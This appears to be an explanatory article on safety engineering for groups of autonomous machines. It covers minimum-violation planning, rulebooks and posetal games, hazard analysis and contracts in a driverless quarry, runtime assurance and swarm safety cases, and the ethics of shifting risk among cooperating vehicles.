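Sometimes a group has too little safety margin to share, and every plan breaks at least one requirement. Suppose a queue of cars is blocking an ambulance. Under plan A, the cars hold their positions and the ambulance loses 30 seconds. Under plan B, the cars leave their lanes to let it through, and each car breaks its own rule about distance from other vehicles.

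A planner that accepts only plans that break no rules will find none here and report failure. The cars will then probably stay where they are. This is effectively plan A, but nobody has compared it with plan B.

### Measuring a breach and finding the least bad plan

Minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks the rules least. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) writes each requirement in linear temporal logic and gives it a reward. A plan earns the reward only if it satisfies the requirement, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total. A single state can record the positions of several robots, so the method can also plan for a team.

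Ten requirements can be satisfied or broken in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and checking each combination separately could take 1,024 searches. Tůmová and colleagues instead combined all the requirements into one graph and searched it once. The graph can still become very large when the requirements are long.

All-or-nothing rewards are crude for safety, because a car that crosses a lane line for one second loses as much reward as one that spends a minute on the wrong side of the road. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) measured violations by time instead. Their "level of unsafety" is the least time that one would have to delete from a trip for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. If a car spends 4 seconds outside its lane while passing a parked van, deleting those 4 seconds leaves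 a trip that obeys the rule, so with a weight of 2 the level of unsafety is 8.

They add up the levels for rules of the same rank. They then choose the plan that is less unsafe in the top rank, and consider the next rank only if the plans tie.

The algorithm picks random states that the car could reach and joins them into a graph. Each connection has a penalty equal to its duration multiplied by the weights of the rules it breaks. The least unsafe plan is the path to the destination with the lowest total penalty. Reyes Castro and colleagues proved that the result approaches the best possible plan as the graph grows, and ran the algorithm on a driverless vehicle meant for on-demand city trips.

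However, their planner considers only trips that reach the destination, and chooses the least unsafe of them. That is reasonable if the only rule the car might break is lane-keeping, but a car shouldn't run somebody over because every other route is closed. An engineer could prevent this by also allowing the trip to end with the car stopped and waiting safely.

### Ranking and weighting the ambulance's delay

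If the group ranks the ambulance's delay above the cars' gap rules, it chooses Plan B, which does better on delay, regardless of how the plans compare on gaps. If the group instead adds up points, with 1 point for each second of delay and 5 for each car that breaks its gap rule, it chooses the plan with fewer points.

| Cars | Plan A | Plan B | Weighted sum picks | Strict ranking picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
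| 5 | 30 | 25 | B | B |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | Either | B |
| 8 | 30 | 40 | A | B |

The ranking keeps many small breaches from together outweighing a serious delay. With the weighted sum, each extra car strengthens the case for making the ambulance wait, even if no car would be in much danger.

But the ranking ignores numbers. It would require 200 cars to leave their lanes to save the ambulance a single second. With the weighted sum they would stay in their lanes, because the delay would count for 1 point and the lane departures for 1,000. Whether numbers should count when people are at risk is partly a moral question.

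Weighting also needs a common scale for seconds of delay and broken gap rules, and somebody has to justify the figure of 5 points per car. At 3 points per car, the eight cars would have moved, because the penalty would have been 24 points for moving and 30 for not moving. The altruistic condition of Butler and colleagues is also a weighting method, and its priorities of 1 and 1,000 need the same kind of justification.

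With either method, the score should measure how dangerous a breach is. The rear lorry in the convoy, for example, was 68 metres short of its required gap but could still stop in time. Its breach would score high if measured by the missing metres, but close to zero if measured by the chance and force of a collision.

### Making weights behave like a ranking

Weights can reproduce a ranking if they are far enough apart. Tůmová and colleagues point out that rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 do this for four requirements, because each reward is larger than the sum of the lower ones. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a similar idea to degrees of violation. It divides the violations into discrete steps and uses bit-shifting to combine them into one number, with the more important rules in the higher binary digits. Ordinary optimisation software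 can then find the best plan.

Weights preserve the ranking only if the engineer knows how large the lower-ranked violations can get. If eight cars' gap rules are worth 1 point each and the ambulance's passage is worth 9, the ambulance comes first, as intended. If two more cars join the queue, the ten cars' rules are together worth 10 points, and the ambulance has to wait. Cars can join an ecosystem at any time, so it would be safer to store the ranking itself than a set of weights calculated for a particular group.

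### Rulebooks

A full ranking requires someone to decide which rule in each pair takes priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that allows some pairs to be left undecided. The researchers developed the method at nuTonomy, a driverless car company.

In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. Censi and colleagues recommend choosing scores that can still guide a car when it has to break the rule. A speed-limit rule could count the time spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so only briefly. A collision rule could measure the kinetic energy transferred to people, so a car that is going to hit someone slows down first.

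Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule r on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule r′ on which x scores better:

r(x) > r(y) ⇒ there is an r′ above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

In one of their examples, a car comes to an obstacle in its lane and has four options.

| Plan | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
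| a: stay behind it | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| c: pass with more room | No | No | Yes | Third shortest |
| d: pass with even more room | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Suppose that getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length lowest, with clearance and lane-keeping in between and unranked against each other. Plans b, c and d all beat plan a because they get past the obstacle. Plan c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But c is better than b on clearance and worse on lane-keeping, and no higher rule separates them. The rulebook therefore leaves b and c incomparable, and a carmaker may choose either.

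Engineers can fill such gaps by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook already contained. A government could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers complete it. Censi and colleagues argue that public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should determine the priorities concerning safety and liability.

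A rulebook can also combine ranking with weighting. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines minimum-violation planning this way, with a hierarchy of rules and a weight for each. For the ambulance, a regulator could rank preventing delays of more than 10 seconds above the gap rules, and weigh shorter delays against breaking those rules. Eight cars would then move to save the ambulance 30 seconds, but 200 cars would not move to save it one second. The regulator would still have to justify both the 10-second threshold and the weights.

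In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

### When every member has its own ranking

A rulebook guides a single decision maker, but in an ecosystem each member chooses for itself. In *Posetal Games*, Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues (2021) extended rulebooks to several players, each with its own partly ranked set of rules (a "poset", or partially ordered set). They looked for Nash equilibria, combinations of plans in which no player could do better by its own ranking if it changed only its own plan.

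Zanardi and colleagues give two conditions on the players' rankings, either of which guarantees an equilibrium when each player has finitely many plans. They also prove that making the rankings more detailed can remove equilibria but never add any. Having fewer equilibria makes the group's behaviour more predictable, but enough detail could remove them all.

An equilibrium can still be bad for the group. Suppose two cars are blocking the ambulance, which can get through only if both move. Each car ranks letting the ambulance through above keeping its own gap rule. Both cars moving is an equilibrium, because a car that moved back would block the ambulance again. Both staying is also an equilibrium, because a car that moved alone would break its gap rule without helping the ambulance. The ambulance can therefore remain stuck even though both cars put it first. A central planner using the same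 ranking would move both cars.

The players therefore also need a way to settle on the same equilibrium. The two oncoming cars Kim and colleagues described had the same problem, because each car's move was safe only if the other made the matching one.

### Ships with conflicting duties

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, tested posetal games on simulated ships. The international collision regulations assign duties to pairs of vessels. One vessel may have to give way, while the other has to "stand on" (keep its course and speed). With three vessels, these duties can conflict. For example, a ship may have to stand on for a vessel overtaking it and, at the same time, turn to avoid another crossing its path.

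The regulations put avoiding collisions first but do not rank giving way against standing on, so Lercher and colleagues left those two duties unranked. Each ship can add private goals, such as a short route, below its legal duties. The researchers define a joint plan as legal if each ship breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do. Because private goals only add detail to the legal ranking, they cannot turn an illegal plan into an equilibrium.

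In one encounter, three ships approached each other in a triangle, each with 41 possible routes. Of the 68,921 combinations, 102 were legal equilibria. Adding the ships' private goals reduced these to 17. When one ship ranked giving way above standing on, 11 were left, and when another chose the opposite ranking, 6 were left.

Ships can find these equilibria without revealing their private goals. In belief play, each ship lists the joint plans that would be equilibria if the other ships had no goals beyond their legal duties, then sends them its list. Lercher and colleagues proved that the plans on every list are exactly the true equilibria, because each ship has checked its own part using its real goals. The ships then choose the listed plan with the least severe collisions. If several plans tie, they choose the one with the smallest total breach of the other duties.

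A simpler method passes one joint plan from ship to ship. Each ship replaces its own route with the best response to the others' routes, until no ship changes its route. In four encounters, this took 11 to 18 messages on average, compared with 22 to 271 for belief play. It never found the best equilibrium from a single starting plan, but with ten it found the best one in three encounters and came close in the fourth.

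### What the ships' rule-breaking showed

Lercher and colleagues applied the method to seven encounters between two and four ships. None of the chosen plans led to a collision. In the triangle, all three ships turned to starboard to give way, which broke their duty to stand on. An audit classed every breach in the seven encounters as "forced", meaning that the ship could not have reduced it without doing worse on another duty that either ranked higher or had no set ranking relative to the one it breached.

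The audit covers only what each ship could have changed alone. In the two-car example, if both cars stayed put, neither could have freed the ambulance alone, so both would pass this kind of audit. It therefore matters that the ships also chose the best equilibrium for the group.

The researchers also made one ship ignore the rules and head straight for its destination at full speed. In three of four cases, they could identify that ship from public information. In the fourth, going straight ahead happened to be legal.

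The ships committed to complete routes before the encounter began, whereas real ships would have to replan as conditions changed. Larger groups would also be much harder to handle, because six ships with 41 routes each would have nearly 5 billion combinations. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) reports similar difficulties in games where every player has a full ranking. In its method, players take turns improving their plans, which gives approximate solutions in simulated traffic.

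### Ties and unforeseen cases

Leaving rules unranked gives regulators less to decide in advance, but the group still has to choose an action. The ships break ties by adding up their breaches, with equal weight for every ship, so even this ranking method uses a weighted sum. A fixed rule that every ship knows settles any remaining ties.

A full ranking avoids most ties but may lead to a bad choice in situations its designers didn't foresee. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way when the rulebook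 ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse.

The second rulebook therefore led to a faster crash but spared the people in the other lane, who had done nothing wrong. Someone who approved the rule "avoid collisions that are your fault" might not have realised that it could lead to a harder impact.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to plans whose outcomes are uncertain. But if the top rule simply scored the probability of a collision, a plan with a risk of 1.00 in a million would beat one with a risk of 1.01 in a million, even if the first plan held up an ambulance for an hour. Rounding the scores would make such plans tie, and they could then be compared on lower rules, though two nearly equal risks could still round to different values.

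### What a member could gain by lying

With the weighted sum, five cars should move for the ambulance because their breaches total 25 points and delaying the ambulance counts for 30. If one owner's software falsely reports that its car's breach is worth 11 points, the total rises to 31 and the ambulance waits. With the strict ranking, the same lie would not change the result. The car would have to report that moving would break a rule ranked above the ambulance, for example by hitting a cyclist, and the other cars might be able to detect that there was no cyclist.

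In the ship simulations, the legal scores depend on the ships' positions and speeds, which others can observe. But a ship's goals are private, so it could cheat undetected in belief play by listing only the equilibria that suit it. If any of those were also on every other ship's list, the group would have to choose among them. The result would still be legal but might be worse for the other ships.

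Charging members for priority could discourage exaggeration. In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023), robots bid to go first when they would otherwise tie, and the payment depends on how much waiting harms the others. A central program has to run the auction. Because the robots cannot see each other's bids, the scheme uses random values in place of those bids when calculating the payment. An ambulance shouldn't have to outbid a delivery van, so a regulator would need to fix the ambulance's priority before the bidding started.

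## How can engineers show that such a group is acceptably safe?

Lercher and colleagues needed no permission to let simulated ships break their duties. A company that wants real machines to do this will usually need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a group, the argument has to cover the hazards that arise between members and what each member may expect of the others. It also has to explain how the group will detect when one of those expectations is not met.

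### Looking for dangerous messages in a quarry

In Volvo Construction Equipment's Electric Site project, eight driverless haulers carried crushed rock across a quarry, while people drove the excavator and the wheel loader. A central program called fleet control gave the haulers their missions and managed traffic. An operator could take over one hauler at a time by remote control, for example to remove it for repair.

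Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, used this site to try out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the commands that pass between parts of a system. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the quarry, the losses were injuries and damage to equipment, and the hazards included a hauler getting too close to a person. The engineers then draw a diagram of who sends which commands to whom. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if it

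- fails to arrive,
- arrives when it shouldn't,
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

To take over a hauler, the operator sends a request to fleet control. If fleet control agrees, it sends the hauler an approval, and the hauler switches to remote control. Baumgart and colleagues judged that a late request would only frustrate the operator. But an approval sent by mistake would be dangerous, because the hauler might keep moving with nobody controlling it. In their first session on this small part of the site, they identified 15 unsafe control actions.

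These judgements depend on why the operator wants control. If a hauler were heading towards a person and the site had no separate emergency stop, a late request could be fatal.

Other messages are dangerous if they are late, even in routine work. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat studied the same kind of quarry with two older methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "late" and "incorrect" to each message. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The table shows some of the HAZOP results.

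| Problem | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The loader's position arrives late | Tampering with the link, or loss of the GPS signal | A hauler gets too close to another machine |
| A hauler keeps sending the same message | A fault in the hauler | A hauler gets too close to a machine or a person |
| A hauler receives the wrong route | A wrong command from the loader or the site manager | A hauler enters an area where people are working |
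| A mission goes to the wrong hauler | A person's mistake | As above, or damage to a machine |

If the loader is moving at 3 metres per second and its position report arrives 2 seconds late, the loader could be 6 metres closer than the hauler's software calculates.

Finding a hazard is easier than fixing it. Ul Muram and colleagues recommend an efficient networking protocol to address the hazard of a wrong route, but this would not stop a wrong command from being delivered. Having a second person confirm any route through an area where people work would probably help more.

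### When each message is correct but the combination is not

Because STPA examines one command at a time, it can miss dangerous combinations. Baumgart and colleagues therefore modelled the remote control, fleet control and one hauler as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states. When they simulated it with communication delays, the hauler ended up with tokens in both its automatic and remote-control states.

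A real hauler can't be in both modes, but the result led them to a mistake that could happen, in which an operator hands back a hauler by accident and immediately asks for it again. By then, fleet control has already told the hauler to return to automatic mode. If messages are delayed, the hauler may receive conflicting commands and end up in the wrong mode, even though each command was reasonable when fleet control sent it. In their guidance for engineers, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat add that ordinary STPA can also miss deadlocks and unreachable safe states.

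Petri nets get complicated quickly. A hauler can be in automatic or remote mode, and fleet control's record of its mode can be right or wrong. That makes four combinations for one hauler and 4⁸ = 65,536 for eight.

The quarry is still simpler than an ecosystem because one company is in charge. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat class it as a directed system of systems in *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS*. If the analysis reveals a dangerous sequence of commands, the company can change fleet control. When machines have different owners, the owners need some kind of agreement instead.

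### What members can promise each other

Engineers can write such an agreement as an assume-guarantee contract. It consists of an assumption A about what others will do and a guarantee G about what this member will do. The member keeps the contract as long as

A ⇒ G,

which means that if A is true, G must be true too.

Suppose a hauler guarantees that it will not bring itself within 5 metres of a wheel loader, assuming that the loader sends its position every half second and never exceeds 2 metres per second. The hauler is approaching at 6 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared.

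Now the loader's transmitter fails. The hauler detects this half a second after the last message, by which time it has travelled 3 metres. It then brakes for 3 seconds and travels another 9 metres. In those three and a half seconds, the loader could move 7 metres towards it. The hauler therefore stays at least 5 metres from the loader only if the gap was at least 3 + 9 + 7 + 5 = 24 metres when the last message arrived.

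If the gap was 15 metres, the two machines could collide. Yet the hauler would have kept its contract, because A was false and the contract requires nothing in that case. The engineers need to add a rule that applies while messages are still arriving, such as "drive at 6 metres per second only when the loader is at least 24 metres away". The hauler then has room to stop if the messages cease. (The loader's driver could still run into the stationary hauler, which no promise about the hauler's movement can prevent.)

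Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the hauler's contract requires it to stay on its road as long as the loader stays off it, and the loader's contract requires it to stay off that road as long as the hauler stays on it. If the hauler leaves the road just as the loader drives onto it, both assumptions are false, so neither machine has broken its contract.

### Certificates with conditions

Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, so that machines can check such promises when they connect. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a tractor and a baler, a machine that gathers cut hay into bales. The baler can set the tractor's speed and steering, even if another company built the tractor.

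The baler's maker analyses the hazards of the baler and tractor working together, such as the tractor accelerating unexpectedly. It deals with causes inside the baler in the usual way, and turns causes inside the tractor into requirements for the tractor. A certificate can contain several guarantees, each with its own requirements. For example, the baler might be allowed to drive at 15 km/h with a tractor whose speed control meets a strict standard, but only at 6 km/h with one that meets a weaker standard. With any other tractor, the driver would stay in control.

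Safety experts or an authorised body check the certificate before the machine goes into use. The machines then only have to work out which demands are met, using simple "and" and "or" conditions. Machines that depend on no others go first and pass their results up to the one in charge. This order prevents circular guarantees, but it requires one machine to be in charge.

Schneider and colleagues think this is necessary anyway, because somebody has to be responsible for the safety of the whole group. Their example assumes that farm-machinery makers have agreed to give the baler's maker this responsibility. Four vehicles meeting at an intersection would have to settle who is responsible within seconds. They would also need a common format for their guarantees, and Schneider and colleagues call the lack of shared formats and protocols a significant obstacle.

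### When nobody is responsible for the whole

SafeCOP, a European research project (2016–2019), dealt with groups in which no single organisation is responsible for everything. It had 28 partners and a budget of about 11 million euros. Pop, Scholle and colleagues set out its plans in *The SafeCOP ECSEL Project*.

Competing companies may not want to show each other their designs. Under the SafeCOP plan, company A would therefore write its safety case using only the evidence that company B was willing to publish. It would turn this evidence into demands on B's machine, and the safety case would hold only while B's machine met them. A program called the Runtime Manager would check during operation that these demands were met. If one was not, or if the program detected abnormal behaviour, it would switch off the cooperation and put the machine into a "degraded mode".

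Designing that mode is the difficult part. Pop and colleagues warned that stopping is often inappropriate, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a vehicle that simply stops has not necessarily reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Switching off cooperation can itself endanger a member that depends on it, as the rear lorry in the convoy depended on its radio.

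SafeCOP also planned provisional certificates. A group might start with permission to operate only in a laboratory, then move to wider use as its machines collected evidence. That would let engineers learn from operation without exposing the public to an untested group. But a group could run for months without any demand failing and collect no evidence about the degraded mode, so the engineers would have to cause some failures on purpose.

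### Using the present risk instead of the worst case

A certificate checked before operation has to allow for bad conditions that may rarely occur. Schneider and colleagues propose dynamic risk management, in which a machine keeps estimating its current risk and its current ability to stay safe while it runs. The risk depends on things such as the weather and what others nearby are likely to do. The ability to stay safe depends on the machine's own condition and the guarantees it has from its partners. A trust value could be one of the inputs to these estimates. The machine then adjusts its behaviour, for example by changing the parameters in the following-distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

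The gain can be large. Suppose a hauler brakes at 2 metres per second squared with no delay. If it has to allow for somebody stepping out 4 metres ahead, it can drive at no more than 4 metres per second. If it has information that nobody is within 25 metres, it can drive at 10 metres per second.

But if that information is wrong and somebody steps out 4 metres ahead, the hauler hits them at about 9 metres per second, whereas at the lower speed it would have stopped just in time.

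Schneider and colleagues would therefore keep a simple last layer of protection that doesn't depend on the risk estimate. They consider it an open question whether risk estimates that use AI can be made as dependable as conventional safety software. Assessing a machine's abilities is easier, since ConSerts can handle much of it with ordinary engineering methods. They say work on the complete approach is "just at the beginning".

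Where engineers put the safety check also matters. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated several spacecraft with software that steps in when a planned movement would be unsafe. In their randomised tests, a central version of this software never failed to keep the group safe, but separate versions sometimes did. Ecosystems often have no central computer to do this. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), the single-robot methods it reviewed do not explicitly address duties that several robots share.

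### How much evidence a change needs

When a machine changes its own behaviour, the safety case its engineers wrote may no longer apply. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts such changes into four types according to the evidence they need. Its example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller. The hazard is water leaving the heater at over 90°C for more than 2 seconds.

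| Type | The change | What engineers must show | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety functions | The change cannot interfere with them | A separate monitor shuts off the heater whatever the controller does |
| I | Uses options that are safe wherever the system may operate | Every option is safe, the system uses no others, and it switches safely | Ten controller settings, all tested for every permitted condition |
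| II | Uses options that are safe only under certain conditions | As for Type I, but also that the conditions hold now, and that the system can cope if they fail or that failure is very unlikely | A fast setting for a fast inflow of water below 2°C |
| III | Creates new options while running | The system's own tests are suitable, it rejects options that fail them, and it responds to warning signs | A neural network that the heater modifies and tests in simulation |

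For Types II and III, part of the safety case changes during operation. The Type III heater, for example, records how long its water has been within 5% of the temperature limit. If the total reaches 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets the controller.

The hauler that drives at 6 metres per second only while it receives the loader's position fits Type II. But a Type II change may only add conditions, and the hauler removes one when it returns to a slower speed that is safe without the messages. The definition therefore covers the start of the arrangement but not its end. Engineers could perhaps argue that the return is a Type I change, since the slower speed is safe with or without the messages.

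The types also describe one system at a time. Suppose an update makes the loader send its position every 2 seconds instead of every half second. The update does not affect the loader's brakes or steering, so it would be Type 0 for the loader alone. But the hauler would need a gap of 36 metres instead of 24. In a group, engineers would have to classify each change by its effect on every member that relies on the changed system.

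They would also have to update several safety cases together. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where experts agreed that safety cases for autonomous systems need updating during operation, but noted that these cases have no standard structure. Some researchers treat a safety case as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others see it mainly as a way for people to communicate. Two makers could therefore each have a sound safety case that the other's software cannot read.

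### Setting limits for a whole swarm

Robot swarms need different requirements because their behaviour emerges from many robots following local rules. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that existing standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots but not swarms. Their process for building a safety case has six stages, from defining its scope to testing the finished swarm. Engineers add to the safety case at each stage and can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

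Their example is a swarm that stores and returns coats at events with 50 to 10,000 people. They require that, in normal operation, the swarm has fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 metres per second and its robots come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. With faults, the limits rise to two collisions and 20 approaches.

Some of the limits apply to the group and others to each member. One group limit is that fewer than 10% of the robots can be standing still away from the delivery site at any moment. In a swarm of 100, that limit alone would let the same nine robots block a corridor all evening. But a limit on each member requires every robot away from the delivery site to move at least once every 100 seconds.

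Engineers can require that fewer than five robots ask a trained worker for help at once. A limit like this addresses the problem Waymo had in San Francisco, when too many cars asked for help together. Engineers still have to decide what the other robots should do while they wait.

Some of the numbers in the requirements would be very hard to check. If communications fail in 10% of the robots, the requirements allow serious collisions to rise by less than 0.1%. With a normal rate of just under one a day, that is about one extra collision in 1,000 days, and it would take far longer than that to tell such a small increase from chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements, and they checked nearly all of them in a simulation of a 4-metre by 4-metre laboratory. They had not yet worked through the whole process for a single swarm.

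Evidence from working sites is generally scarce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies. The mining study used laboratory tests and simulation but still needed stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions. The study of human-robot teams included physical experiments, but only on narrowly defined tasks. The University of York's *Safety assurance of cooperating construction equipment in semi-automated sites (SUCCESS)* describes how researchers turned Volvo's training simulators into a digital twin of the quarry and tested dangerous scenarios on it. They also showed that geofences, or virtual boundaries, could help manage risk during operation. A simulator can reveal a bad design, but engineers need measurements from a real quarry to know how often messages arrive late there.

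### What to settle before suspending a member's requirement

The list below combines these methods because none of them alone covers everything engineers should specify before a group may suspend a member's safety requirement. It starts by treating "suspend the rule" as a command and applying the STPA questions to it. A command that could arrive by mistake needs a reliable trigger, and one that could last too long needs a time limit. Contracts and certificates add the conditions that must hold while the rule is suspended, and AERoS shows how to set looser limits for abnormal operation. The Petri net result is a reason to plan the return to normal as carefully as the suspension.

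Suppose an ambulance is trying to reach an injured worker in the quarry, and a hauler is blocking the road. The hauler can pull in only beside a parked wheel loader, which would break its 5-metre rule.

| What to specify | Quarry example | Do current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirement | The hauler's distance from the loader; its rules about people on foot still apply | Yes. Hazard analysis links each rule to the harm it prevents. |
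| Trigger | Fleet control confirms that the ambulance is blocked, and the loader's driver confirms that the loader is parked | Mostly. ConSerts and the Runtime Manager can check conditions, but their purpose is to decide when cooperation is safe, not when a breach is justified. |
| Limit | No closer than 2 metres and no faster than 0.5 metres per second | Partly. AERoS and ConSerts allow several levels, but engineers have to justify the numbers. |
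| Duration | Until the ambulance has passed, or 2 minutes at most | Partly. Engineers can write and monitor a time limit, but these methods give little help in choosing one. |
| Who is exposed | The loader's driver, and anyone else near the hauler | Partly. Hazard analysis identifies people at risk, but does not routinely compare each person's risk with and without the suspension. |
| Return to normal | The hauler backs out slowly once the driver confirms that the way is clear, and the rule applies again at 5 metres | Only in part. Petri nets can expose mistakes in the handover, but the Type II definition leaves out the return. |

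A time limit needs its own fallback. If the 2 minutes ran out while the ambulance was still passing, a hauler that immediately tried to restore its 5-metre distance could drive into the ambulance. It would be safer for the hauler to stay where it is, with its brakes on, and alert the site operator.

The people at risk may also change during the suspension. If the loader's driver climbs out to help the injured worker, the cab no longer protects the driver, and the hauler's rules about people on foot should stop it from moving. In *2.4. Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat recommend identifying the people at risk across the whole site before analysing individual machines. This makes it easier to include people such as the ambulance crew, who aren't in any single machine's list of hazards.

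Researchers have studied returning to normal less than entering a safe state, though *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines how a private car can rejoin traffic after an emergency stop, or go for repair if it can't. In a group, the members must also agree on which rules apply. If fleet control restores the 5-metre rule but the hauler never receives the message, fleet control might send the loader back to work while the hauler is still 2 metres away. Fleet control should therefore keep the loader parked until the hauler confirms that the rule is back in force and that it is at least 5 metres away.

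## Who may be put at greater risk for the sake of the group?

Whether a group should be allowed to increase a danger depends partly on whether the harm would fall on a machine, its passengers, or people outside the group. While the quarry's hauler was breaking its 5-metre rule, the person most at risk was probably the loader's driver, who at least knew about it. On a public road, the person most at risk might be a cyclist who has never heard of the group.

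Damage to machines is the easiest case. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a German government commission, sets out 20 rules for driverless cars. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. By that standard, a building's control system may let a fire pump burn out while people escape. The commission recognised that damage to property can also lead to injuries, for example if it cuts off a city's power, but kept the simple rule because cars cannot yet predict such consequences reliably.

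Passengers usually benefit from the trip, although a child or an employee may have had little choice about taking it. Outsiders bear a risk without sharing the benefit. The last sentence of rule 9 protects them by stating that those who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This clearly covers a pedestrian on the pavement, but it is less clear whether it covers a motorist behind a lorry platoon, who has nothing to do with the platoon but also creates risks by driving.

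### Ten vehicles and one exposed place

In an invented example, ten vehicles, each carrying one person, make the same trip. If the vehicles don't cooperate, each person has a 2 in a million risk of being killed. If they do, the risk falls to 1 in a million for nine of the people but rises to 3 in a million for the person in the last vehicle.

| Arrangement | Risk to each of nine people | Risk to the tenth | Total |
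|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone travels alone | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Group with fixed places | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Group that takes turns | 1.2 on average | 1.2 on average | 12 |

If the ten vehicles made the trip a million times, cooperating would reduce the expected number of deaths from 20 to 12. But if their places are fixed, the person at the back faces a 50% higher risk of death than when travelling alone. If the vehicles take turns at the back, each person makes nine trips at a risk of 1 in a million and one trip at a risk of 3 in a million, for an average of 1.2 in a million.

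Simulations have produced a milder version of this pattern. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tested a driverless car in 683 traffic scenarios. One version of the car's software minimised only the car's own risk, measured by the expected severity of collisions. A second version gave equal weight to the car's risk and other road users' risk, which raised the car's risk by about 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third version, which considered only the others, did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger.

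The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, and the researchers chose how well they could predict its movements, so the percentages may not hold on real roads. If the percentages did hold, the car's passengers would bear the increased risk, perhaps without knowing it.

### When a lower total hides a transfer of risk

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that lower total risk is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable safety. One reason is risk transfer, in which particular people face more danger even though total risk falls. This transfer may appear only as a pattern in accident statistics, or designers may build it in deliberately, for example by programming a car to hit one person instead of several.

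In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and 7,522 of those killed in 2022 were pedestrians. If robotaxis replaced all other traffic, annual deaths would fall to about 22,600, but all the victims would be pedestrians, including people who couldn't afford to ride in a robotaxi.

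Total risk can also fall for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where one safety feature hides the harm another feature does. They cite an analysis of early users of a driving automation feature, which estimated that their crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Their cars still crashed less often than the average US car, which lacked comparable safety equipment.

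The same thing could happen with the ten vehicles. Suppose they needed better brakes before joining, and the brakes alone would have cut each person's risk to 1 in a million. The total would then have been 10 without cooperation, so cooperating would have raised it to 12. To find out whether cooperation helps, engineers need to compare the group with the same vehicles driving separately with the same equipment.

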